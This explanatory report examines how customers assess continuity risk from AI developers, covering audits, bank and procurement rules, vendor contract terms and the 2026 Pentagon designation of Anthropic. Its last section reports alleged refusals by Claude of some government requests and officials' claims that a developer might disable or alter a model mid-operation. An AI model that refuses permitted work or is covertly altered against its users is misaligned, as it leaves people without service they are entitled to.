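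Many answers also refer the customer to an audit. Google keeps its detailed continuity plans private and cites its SOC 2 report, an independent auditor's report on a service company's controls, as proof that the plans exist and work. CISA lets a supplier with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 security certificate skip the rest of the information security section. A supplier that can prove full alignment with a particular federal supply-chain standard can skip everything, including the question about losing staff. Bregkou notes that AIUC-1, a newer certification for AI agents, leaves human resources and business continuity to SOC 2 and ISO 27001. A customer who follows these references therefore depends on what the auditors test.

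### What SOC 2 covers

SOC 2 auditors use criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security. The company being audited can add any of four other categories: availability, confidentiality, accurate processing and privacy. A customer worried about interruptions should therefore check that the report includes availability.

The criteria deal with governance more directly than most of the questionnaires do. They require the board to be independent of management and to oversee internal control, the company's system of checks and safeguards. The company must also show that it is committed to attracting, developing and keeping competent people.

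Guidance attached to the criteria goes further, suggesting that a company plan for succession in roles important to internal control and consider how a change of leaders could affect its safeguards. It also suggests a confidential channel, such as a whistleblower hotline. These suggestions are optional, and a company can get a clean report without following all of them.

Succession planning requirements for roles important to internal control cover fewer people than they seem to. A head of security clearly holds such a role, so a careful developer would plan for that person's replacement. The requirements might not cover the only researcher who fully understands how the company trains its models, even if that person's departure would delay the next release by six months.

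The independence criterion could even count in favour of the board behind OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, because that board was able to overrule its chief executive. A board that never challenged its chief executive would meet the criterion less well, but would probably have caused customers less disruption that month.

### How an auditor tests a control

For a Type 1 SOC 2 report, an auditor assesses whether controls are suitably designed as of a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

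Suppose a developer promises to remove employees' access on the day they leave, and 250 people left during the year. The auditor might pick 25 of them and compare their leaving dates with the system's records of when their access was removed. If the developer was late for ten of the 250, the sample would have a chance of about two in three of including at least one of them. The auditor reports any late removals it finds, and the customer can judge how serious they are.

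Sampling works for events that happen often, such as staff departures, of which a company may have 250 in a year. The same company may go a decade without a fight over control, which leaves the auditor nothing to sample. The auditor can read the board's minutes to confirm that directors met and discussed security risks, but directors who are about to dismiss the chief executive can still meet on schedule and keep excellent minutes.

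Proof of a succession plan has a similar weakness. An auditor can confirm that the plan exists and names a replacement for each role. OpenAI's board named an interim chief executive when it dismissed Sam Altman, but that didn't prevent the crisis, because the employees refused to accept his dismissal.

Audit reports are also out of date by the time customers rely on them. A report on calendar year 2025 might come out in February 2026 and still be the latest available in November. A dispute that began in January 2026 would by then have run for ten months outside the audited period.

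### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is its newer counterpart for managing AI. Independent bodies certify companies against them. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit every year.

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 has 93 controls, of which eight concern people. These cover background checks, employment terms, training, discipline, duties after leaving, confidentiality, remote work and the reporting of security incidents. They mainly address the risk that employees will leak data or make mistakes, and have little to do with how much the company would be harmed if key employees left.

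The 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 include requirements that a company define who is responsible for its AI systems, record the people and skills they need, and give people a way to report concerns about its AI work. Those reports could give early warning of a staff dispute like the one over DeepMind's military contracts. Customers would not get that warning, because the reports go to managers and customers see only the certificate.

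| Item | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and control | Partly: board oversight | No | No |
| Board disputes | No | No | No |
| Named key people and succession | Partly: optional succession planning | No | Partly: records of the skills needed |
| Staff turnover | Partly: commitment to keep competent people | No | No |
| Labour disputes | No | No | No |
| Staff able to alter or stop the service | Partly: limits on access and changes | Partly: limits on access and changes | Partly: defined responsibilities for AI |

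Both ISO standards leave a company to identify many of its own risks. If a developer lists the loss of its chief scientist, the auditor checks that it has dealt with the risk as planned, but a developer could leave that risk out and still be certified. Since 2024 ISO/IEC 27001 has required companies to consider whether climate change is relevant to them, but it has no similar requirement about disputes between their leaders.

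Holding several certificates adds less assurance than it appears to, because their requirements overlap. Bregkou compared the 247 controls behind AI-CAIQ with ISO/IEC 42001 and found that the standard fully matched 145, partly matched 97 and missed only five. This kind of comparison helps suppliers avoid duplicate work, but it can't reveal a risk that both lists leave out.

### What the developers publish

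OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish evidence that outside auditors or the companies themselves have checked their AI services:

| Company | Published evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAIQ self-assessment, on the register since 9 April 2024 | The programming interface and ChatGPT for businesses and universities |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001, on the register since 21 October 2025 | Its system for managing AI |
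| Google | ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 certificates, two further ISO certificates for cloud services, and SOC audits | Google Cloud and Workspace, including generative AI on its Vertex AI platform |

OpenAI's entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry, *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024), appeared less than five months after the board crisis. It contains yes-or-no questions about matters such as backups and encryption, which would have been little help to a customer judging whether such a crisis could recur. The entry also doesn't cover the free version of ChatGPT, which employees may be using without permission. OpenAI separately offers business customers a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

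The Cloud Security Alliance's register entry, *Listings for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), shows Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic also holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and offers customers a SOC 2 Type 2 report. It was an early participant in the register's AI programme, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026).

At Level 1 of the STAR for AI programme, a supplier answers the AI-CAIQ questionnaire itself, as Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains. Level 2 combines an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for which outside auditors assess the supplier's management system, with an automated score for its AI-CAIQ answers. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has a Level 2 heading, but Security Boulevard names only Microsoft and Zendesk as having reached full Level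 2 by May 2026. The heading may refer only to the ISO certificate, which Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, an audit firm's comparison, treats as just one requirement of Level 2.

Google's certificates come from its cloud business. Google Cloud lists the four ISO standards in a handbook for Japanese financial institutions, and a table by Google Cloud (2025) includes generative AI on Vertex AI among the services its ISO and SOC audits cover. DeepMind's researchers develop the Gemini models that customers use on Vertex AI. An audit of the cloud service can show that Google protects customers' data and controls changes to the system, but it is not designed to assess whether those researchers are likely to resign soon.

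### Independent safety ratings

Some nonprofits rate AI developers on safety, covering governance and whistleblowing in more detail than the security audits do. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. In the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven developers. For governance and accountability, Anthropic got an A−, OpenAI a C− and Google DeepMind a D.

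The experts considered each company's legal structure, its lobbying, and how well it protected employees who raise concerns. At the time, OpenAI was the only one of the seven that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Customers can learn from such a policy whether staff are free to report problems that a security questionnaire would miss.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well developers manage the risks of their models. Its ratings also cover governance, including whether anyone inside the company can challenge a risky decision and whether staff feel able to speak up.

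These ratings don't measure what a customer worried about continuity would need to know. Anthropic's structure earns credit because it can put safety ahead of profit, but that same power could delay a model that customers are waiting for. PitchBook gave Anthropic's governance a high score partly because its structure seemed suitable for a share sale. All three organisations use the word "governance", but a customer can't estimate the chance of a boardroom dispute by averaging their scores.

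### In defence of narrow questionnaires

These questionnaires focus on security and data protection for good reasons. A stolen customer database can cause losses and legal trouble within days, and the supplier can usually say for certain whether it encrypts the data. Many customers also have little else at stake. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements can switch to another supplier's within a day if the first supplier's founders fall out.

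Suppliers also can't reliably answer speculative questions. If a customer asked whether a developer's founders were likely to quarrel in the next two years, the sales team would write "no" whatever the truth, and the founders themselves might not know. A supplier that honestly predicted trouble could lose business to one that didn't, so every supplier would eventually give the same answer and customers would learn nothing from it.

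Some questions would create legal problems. Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, so if it told a customer that its chief executive planned to resign, that could be inside information, and the customer's staff would have to avoid trading on it. Asking which employees belong to a union would push a supplier to collect data that European privacy law treats as especially sensitive.

Each extra question also takes time. State of AI estimates that a single questionnaire takes 20 to 40 hours, though the figure comes from companies that sell ways to speed up the process. At 30 hours each, a supplier with 200 customers who all send their own version would spend 6,000 hours a year, about the work of three full-time employees. Standard forms exist to avoid this repetition, but they stay usable only if they don't cover every risk that someone has thought of.

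Some questions about people and control have factual answers, and this defence is weaker against them than against questions that ask for predictions. A developer knows who elects its directors, how many people can approve an emergency change, and what share of its operations staff left last year. It can also test how long the service would run with 30% of that staff absent. HECVAT's question about ownership and CISA's question about losing staff show that standard forms can cover such matters without asking anyone to predict a dispute.

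It is often better to ask about the effect of a disruption than its cause. A week-long outage causes a customer the same loss whether the reason is a strike, a resignation or a flood, so one good continuity question can cover all three. That question would not cover a developer's decision to withdraw a model or change its usage policy, since the systems would still be working. For those cases, the customer needs to know who can make the decision and how much notice the contract guarantees.

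## Rules and contract terms for banks and public buyers

Banks must show regulators that they could cope with losing an important supplier, and public bodies may reject a bidder only on certain grounds. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contract terms leave most of the cost of an interruption with the customer.

### What banks have to assess

Under joint guidance that the main US banking regulators issued in June 2023, using suppliers and other outside parties "does not diminish or remove" a bank's own responsibilities (Federal Register, 2023). KPMG's *Third party risk management* (2023) lists ownership structure, financial condition, governance and "staffing resources and experience with the relevant activity" among the matters a bank reviews. Regulators also expect banks to check the qualifications of key personnel and watch for changes in those personnel during the contract.

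The guidance is not binding law, and it limits "key personnel" to people involved in the service the bank is buying. At an AI developer, that could include the engineers who keep the model running for business customers, but might not include the researcher who understands how to train the next model.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. For services that support critical or important functions, firms must record how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether they have an exit plan and have identified an alternative.

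The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects similar checks. Exit plans for important services must cover an orderly move to a cheaper supplier as well as a "stressed exit", for example after a supplier fails.

| Item | US guidance, 2023 | EU rules under DORA | UK rules on outsourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key personnel | Qualifications, and changes during the contract | Adequate staff in general | Expertise and staff in general |
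| Ownership | Ownership structure | Ultimate parent company | Ownership structure |
| Financial condition | Accounts and public filings | Adequate financial resources | Financial situation |
| Ease of replacement | Possible alternatives and time needed to move | Formal assessment before signing | Alternative or back-up suppliers |
| Exit plan | Contingency plan for moving the work | Documented and tested for critical functions | Planned and stressed exits |

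None of the three rules specifically addresses boardroom disputes or strikes, and a bank could follow all of them without asking whether Anthropic's founders and trustees get along. But the exit plan has to work after any failure, so these rules protect a bank from a boardroom dispute better than the security audits do.

### Direct supervision of critical suppliers

European regulators can also supervise a supplier directly if enough of the financial system depends on it. Outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures at financial firms, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

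In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisors named 19 critical suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud, data centre and network companies and providers of specialist financial technology. The supervisors considered how much a supplier's failure would disrupt the financial system, how important its customers are, how much those customers rely on it for critical functions and how hard it would be to replace. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*), but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

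To designate critical technology providers, the European supervisors started from the registers that financial firms keep, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). These registers may understate how much banks depend on AI developers. A bank that uses Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud has its contract with Amazon, so its register may list Anthropic only as a subcontractor, if at all.

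On 2 December 2026, officials meeting in Paris indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct DORA supervision, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Seyfferth (2026) reported in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* that supervisors expect this to happen. A developer would then have six weeks to object, under the process described in RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

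The UK has a similar scheme. The government first designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, then added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others in November 2026 (Wraight (2026), *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The nine do not appear to include OpenAI or Anthropic. Banks must still do their own due diligence and contingency planning for designated suppliers (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*).

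Direct supervision would let regulators see a developer's management in a way few customers can. EU supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and examine who is responsible for what. The UK rules require critical suppliers to prepare for the end of their service, whatever the reason. If a developer's board were becoming divided, its supervisors might learn of it months before a bank did. But they might not be free to warn the bank, and the bank would still need somewhere to move its work.

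### What public buyers may reject a supplier for

Public procurement law deals with labour mostly through rules on excluding suppliers that have broken the law. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, a public body must exclude a supplier for certain offences, including slavery and wilful refusal to pay the minimum wage, if the problem is continuing or likely to recur. It may exclude a supplier for some less serious labour misconduct. The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires public bodies to exclude companies convicted of using child labour or trafficking people, and allows them to exclude companies that have broken labour law.

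A lawful strike is not one of these grounds, so a public body couldn't use them to reject Google over the risk that the union campaign at DeepMind might end in a strike. It shouldn't want to either, because a rule like that would punish companies whose employees use their legal rights.

A public body can instead examine whether a supplier can do the work. UK law lets it set conditions on financial capacity and technical ability if they are proportionate to the contract, and EU law lets it require enough staff and technical resources. It could ask every bidder to show how the service would run for two weeks with 30% of the operations staff absent. The result would depend on the bidder's cover for absent staff rather than on how content its workforce is, so a bidder in the middle of a pay dispute might still pass.

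If a supplier stops, replacing it can be slow because public bodies normally have to hold a competition. UK and EU law let them skip it in an emergency, but only one they could not have foreseen. A buyer that had been reading about a planned strike for three months might fail that test, so early warning could weaken its legal position unless it acted on it. The safer course is to appoint several suppliers in advance under one framework agreement and move work between them.

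### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to business customers that haven't negotiated their own terms. OpenAI's current equivalent is dated January 2026. *OpenAI Business Terms*, from the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes and summarises its main clauses. Where that leaves gaps, the table uses OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, since replaced, and marks those entries "2025".

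| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Security risk, breach of the rules, legal bar, loss of a vendor, or a "material increase" in cost | Legal requirement, breach of the rules, or preventing harm |
| Supplier's right to end the contract | 30 days' notice, no reason needed | Uncorrected breach or insolvency (2025) |
| Customer's right to leave | At any time | After a material cut in the service, if it acts within five business days |
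| Transfer to a buyer of the business | No consent needed | No consent needed, but 30 days' notice (2025) |
| Limit on compensation | Fees paid in the past 12 months | Amount paid in the past 12 months |
| Events that excuse failure | Anything beyond reasonable control | The same, with examples that include "labor conditions" (2025) |

Anthropic passes some of its supplier risk to customers because it can suspend them if a vendor withdraws or its own costs rise sharply, and it would owe them nothing for the suspension. For example, it could suspend customers if SpaceX stopped renting it processors and it could not replace them in time.

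Neither company's terms let a customer leave because of a change of control. The transfer clauses apply when a developer sells its business, but not when a new owner buys its shares or its founders lose a vote, because the customer's contract is still with the same company. This matters little to Anthropic's customers, who can leave at any time. OpenAI's customers may have committed to a minimum spend, and under the 2025 agreement they owed any unpaid part immediately if they left, unless OpenAI was at fault. A customer that had committed $2 million and paid $500,000 would have owed another $1.5 million.

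Neither document covers the retirement of old models in much detail. Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice in its developer documentation in 2025, but its commercial terms do not mention retirement. An OpenAI customer could argue that losing a model is a material cut in the service. The customer would then have five business days to decide whether to leave, which is very little time for a bank to test a replacement.

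DORA requires a bank's contracts for critical functions to include precise service levels and a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank switches to a replacement. Anthropic's standard terms provide the service "as available" and let Anthropic end the contract in 30 days, so a bank should not accept them for a critical function. DORA therefore changes the contracts banks sign, but it applies to every technology supplier and is not a response to anything about Anthropic.

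### Service credits

Customers often expect service credits, or discounts on future bills, when a supplier misses a promised standard. OpenAI mostly uses the term differently. In its *Service credit terms* (2026), service credits include money a customer has paid in advance, so a contract that mentions them repeatedly may not provide any compensation for an outage.

OpenAI promises 99.9% uptime to customers who pay extra for faster processing, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Under OpenAI's *Priority processing FAQ*, some large customers may receive credits when responses are too slow, but GPT-6 Astra has no speed guarantee.

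Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud. If uptime falls below 99.9% in a month, it credits customers 10% of that month's charge, according to *Azure OpenAI SLA and Support*, a page by the consultancy Redress Compliance. A customer with a monthly bill of $80,000 would receive an $8,000 credit. According to the same page, the guarantee does not cover the retirement of a model.

### Who pays for a strike

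A force majeure clause excuses a company from its obligations when something beyond its control prevents it from meeting them. OpenAI's 2025 agreement gave earthquakes, terrorism, power failures and "labor conditions" as examples. ConductAtlas' *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026) quotes the start of the current clause, which matches the 2025 wording, but doesn't quote the examples. OpenAI's version for US government customers, with an addendum that seems to date from April 2026, still includes "labor conditions", so the current standard terms probably do too.

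A customer could argue that a strike by OpenAI's own researchers is within OpenAI's control, because managers could settle it. The words "labor conditions" in OpenAI's clause make that argument harder to win. Anthropic's clause gives no examples, so its customers would have a better argument, but the outcome would depend on an arbitrator's view of what Anthropic could reasonably have done.

Other customers have obtained the opposite rule. The UK government's standard contracts for cloud services have excluded industrial disputes involving the supplier's own staff from force majeure, so a strike by those staff would not excuse the supplier for failing to deliver. Few contract terms deal directly with staff action, and this one applies to suppliers of all kinds.

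Under the standard terms, a customer would recover little even if it won the argument about force majeure. Both companies exclude lost profits, and Anthropic also excludes the cost of buying a substitute service. If a customer pays Anthropic $400,000 a year and loses $3 million in profit during a strike, it cannot recover that profit, and any other valid claim would be capped at $400,000. The customer bears nearly all the loss whether or not the force majeure clause includes the words "labor conditions".

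### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, customers lost access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for a reason unrelated to staff or founders. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop foreign nationals from using the models. It disabled both for every customer the same day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

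Customers had no time to prepare, and Anthropic's terms freed it from liability because the law had barred it from providing the service. Anthropic's older models kept working, so a customer that had tested its product on one of them could carry on. An older model would be less help as a backup in a strike or the company's collapse, which could affect all of a developer's models at once.

### What a second supplier is worth

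A customer can estimate the yearly cost of depending on one developer:

expected loss = yearly chance of interruption × (days lost × daily loss + switching cost)

For example, an insurer might use one developer's model to process claims. Without the model, delays and extra staff would cost $200,000 a day. Approving and installing a replacement would take 18 days and cost $1 million, so one interruption would cost $4.6 million. If the chance of an interruption that long is 5% a year, the expected loss is $230,000 a year.

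The insurer could keep a second supplier ready for $150,000 a year, which pays for engineers, security reviews and regular tests. An interruption would then last one day and cost $300,000, including $100,000 of switching work.

| Yearly chance of interruption | Expected loss with one supplier | With a second supplier ready | Saving after the $150,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $46,000 | $3,000 | −$107,000 |
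| 5% | $230,000 | $15,000 | $65,000 |
| 10% | $460,000 | $30,000 | $280,000 |

The second supplier pays for itself once the yearly chance of a long interruption reaches about 3.5%. The insurer has little evidence about the true chance. The Fable 5 withdrawal shows that long interruptions happen, but one case is far too few to estimate a yearly rate.

The same calculation can be used to price governance, key-person and staff risk for this customer. Suppose those risks account for one percentage point of the 5%. With a single supplier, they cost the insurer $46,000 a year, so it should give up a discount of at most that much to use a developer without them. With a second supplier, they cost $3,000 a year, which may partly explain why so few buyers ask about a developer's founders.

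The estimate assumes that the second supplier is working when the first one fails. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that while Fable 5 was restricted, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. If the insurer's second supplier would be unavailable in 30% of interruptions, the benefit at a 5% yearly chance of interruption falls to about $150,000, and the insurer only breaks even. Governance risk threatens this assumption less, since a quarrel at Anthropic wouldn't normally stop OpenAI's service, although a strike across several developers would.

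The second supplier may also run short of capacity if many customers try to switch on the same day. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* lets large customers reserve capacity in dollars per minute. Reserving $2 a minute all year would cost about $1.05 million, far more than the insurer stands to save. The insurer would do better to send some of its ordinary work to the second supplier every day, so that it pays for capacity it uses and finds out early if something has stopped working.

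### Protections that need a warning

A tested second supplier protects a customer whatever stops the first one, and so does a model that the customer runs on its own computers, if it performs well enough. Switching is faster if the customer keeps its instructions, test cases and records in a form that another developer's model can use. In any emergency, a customer also needs to know how deeply it has built AI models into its tools. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to establish this after the June suspension (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*).

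Other protections depend on the customer hearing about a dispute in time. It can then postpone a large spending commitment, move its most urgent work or buy temporary capacity, which OpenAI sells for a minimum of 30 days under its *Scale Tier*. To get a warning, the customer could ask for contract clauses that require the supplier to report strike notices, a change in who elects the board, or the departure of the people who run the customer's service. These clauses cost less than a second supplier, but a developer with plenty of customers may refuse them.

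Suppose a union gave a developer in Britain ten days' notice of a strike, the developer told the insurer at once, and the insurer immediately began its 18-day switch. If the service stopped on the first day of the strike, the insurer would still be without it for eight days and pay the $1 million switching cost. Its loss would fall from $4.6 million to $2.6 million. With a second supplier ready, the loss would have been $300,000.

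## The US defence department's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, formally labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Officials said the company's leaders might disable or alter its Claude models during a military operation. The label went much further than the steps a worried customer can usually take, such as negotiating better terms or arranging a backup supplier. It is the clearest public case of a customer acting on distrust of a frontier developer's leaders. Federal judges have disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully.

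### How the dispute began

The fullest public account of the designation is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The defence department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

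That autumn Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department insisted on a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out such attacks reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

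Anthropic and the department also disagreed about what counts as surveillance. The talks collapsed over using Claude for bulk analysis of commercial data on Americans, according to an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, *Defining Moral Reasoning as Supply Chain Risk Threatens America's AI Advantage*. The government can lawfully buy such data from brokers, so a contract allowing all lawful uses would let it use AI to piece together a person's movements and associations.

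On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could force the company to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered in private to help the department move to another supplier.

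### Two posts and two designations

President Trump responded in a post on the social network Truth Social at 3:47 pm on 27 February. He wrote that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for agencies such as the defence department to phase it out. News reports variously call the post an order, a directive or an announcement, but Lin cites no executive order behind it.

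Agencies treated the post as binding. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform the same day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP".

About an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped a caterer at an army base from using Claude to plan its menus. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal power to do this, and government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed it.

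The formal designations followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received them the next day. Breaking Defense (2026) describes two letters, each under a different statute, and links one of the letters to Trump's government-wide order. Any agency can use the statute behind that letter, but Hegseth's determination under it covered only the defence department's own systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

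| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of any agency |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not required by the statute | Required, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Court that reviewed it | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
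| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

The designations were much narrower than Hegseth's post. In April, MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. The department gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### The risk that the department named

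Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, set out the department's reasons in a memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its technology or change a model's behaviour during a military operation if it felt that its limits had been crossed. In a court declaration on 17 March, he said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leadership would alter Claude or shut it off.

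The department argued that a supplier's leaders might restrict, change or withdraw a model in use. It did not base this argument on the risk that employees would strike or refuse work. The closest it came was complaining that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

Anthropic answered the claim about a sudden shutdown with evidence that it could not access, change or switch off a model running on the department's systems. The government did not rebut this evidence. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, and the department would test that model before deciding whether to install it. Michael's second declaration, a week after the first, covered only the risk from updates.

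The remaining risk, that a company could hide a flaw in a new model and testers might miss it, applies to every supplier. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. At the appeal hearing in May, two of the three judges still seemed to see the technology's unpredictability as a reason for caution. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

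The department had better evidence that Claude might refuse a task. In 2025 a commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can be an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. A military user who needs an answer in ten minutes has the same problem whether a refusal is deliberate or accidental. But the department already tested Claude on the tasks it planned to use it for, and such tests could find many of these refusals.

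### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic claimed that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about the limits it wanted on military AI, which would violate the First Amendment, and Lin agreed. Michael himself wrote in his memo that the risk had increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press, and the threat of a designation came only after the dispute was public.

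The department's other actions also suggested that it didn't fear sabotage. Its threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. Officials later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand. Lin held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a company does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

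A month later, the D.C. Circuit reviewed the section 4713 designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk the statute covers. He relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, past refusals of government users' requests, and the disagreement about the overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

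The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. It also found that prompt notice, followed by a chance to contest the decision, was sufficiently fair. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. A supplier that openly limits its product is hard to call an "adversary", but "any person" could include it. Yet the courts also reached opposite conclusions on free speech and fair procedure in the same dispute. The appeals judges gave more weight to the department's judgement on national security, and Lin to what officials had said and done.

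On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, Constantin reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). It argued that the panel's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required.

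By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that day that it probably would, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. A rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins, and the Pentagon's exclusion under section 4713 stands in the meantime. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight Lin's ruling too.

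### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The most visible financial stake was the agreement worth up to $200 million, or $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so at that pace the agreement was worth about 0.3% of its yearly revenue. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the department cancelled Anthropic's contracts after the designation, but government lawyers argued in the California case that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

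Lost business from other customers could be much larger. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If Anthropic lost $3 billion a year in revenue and its value fell in proportion, the company would be worth about $89 billion less than its June valuation. Losing only the $100 million a year would reduce its value by about $3 billion on the same basis. The larger estimate relies on Anthropic's own evidence, and the company had good reason to emphasise the harm.

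Before Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the dispute, and investors had raised similar concerns. The damage had also spread beyond defence work. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

A narrow exclusion can also reduce sales it doesn't forbid. Suppose a software company earns $5 million a year from the Pentagon and $20 million from other customers, all with a product built on Claude. If running a second version on another model just for the Pentagon would cost $1 million a year, the company might move every customer to that model. Anthropic would then lose the commercial work too, even if nobody at the software company distrusted Anthropic's leaders.

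Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus also says the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. No published contract shows that a customer obtained the extra protections the prospectus mentions, so the 100 inquiries are evidence of concern but not of changes to contract terms.

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, shortly before Hegseth's ultimatum, and at $965 billion by June. In court, the government cited this kind of growth as evidence that the company had not been harmed. Lin gave the argument little weight because the March injunction had blocked the measures during most of that period.

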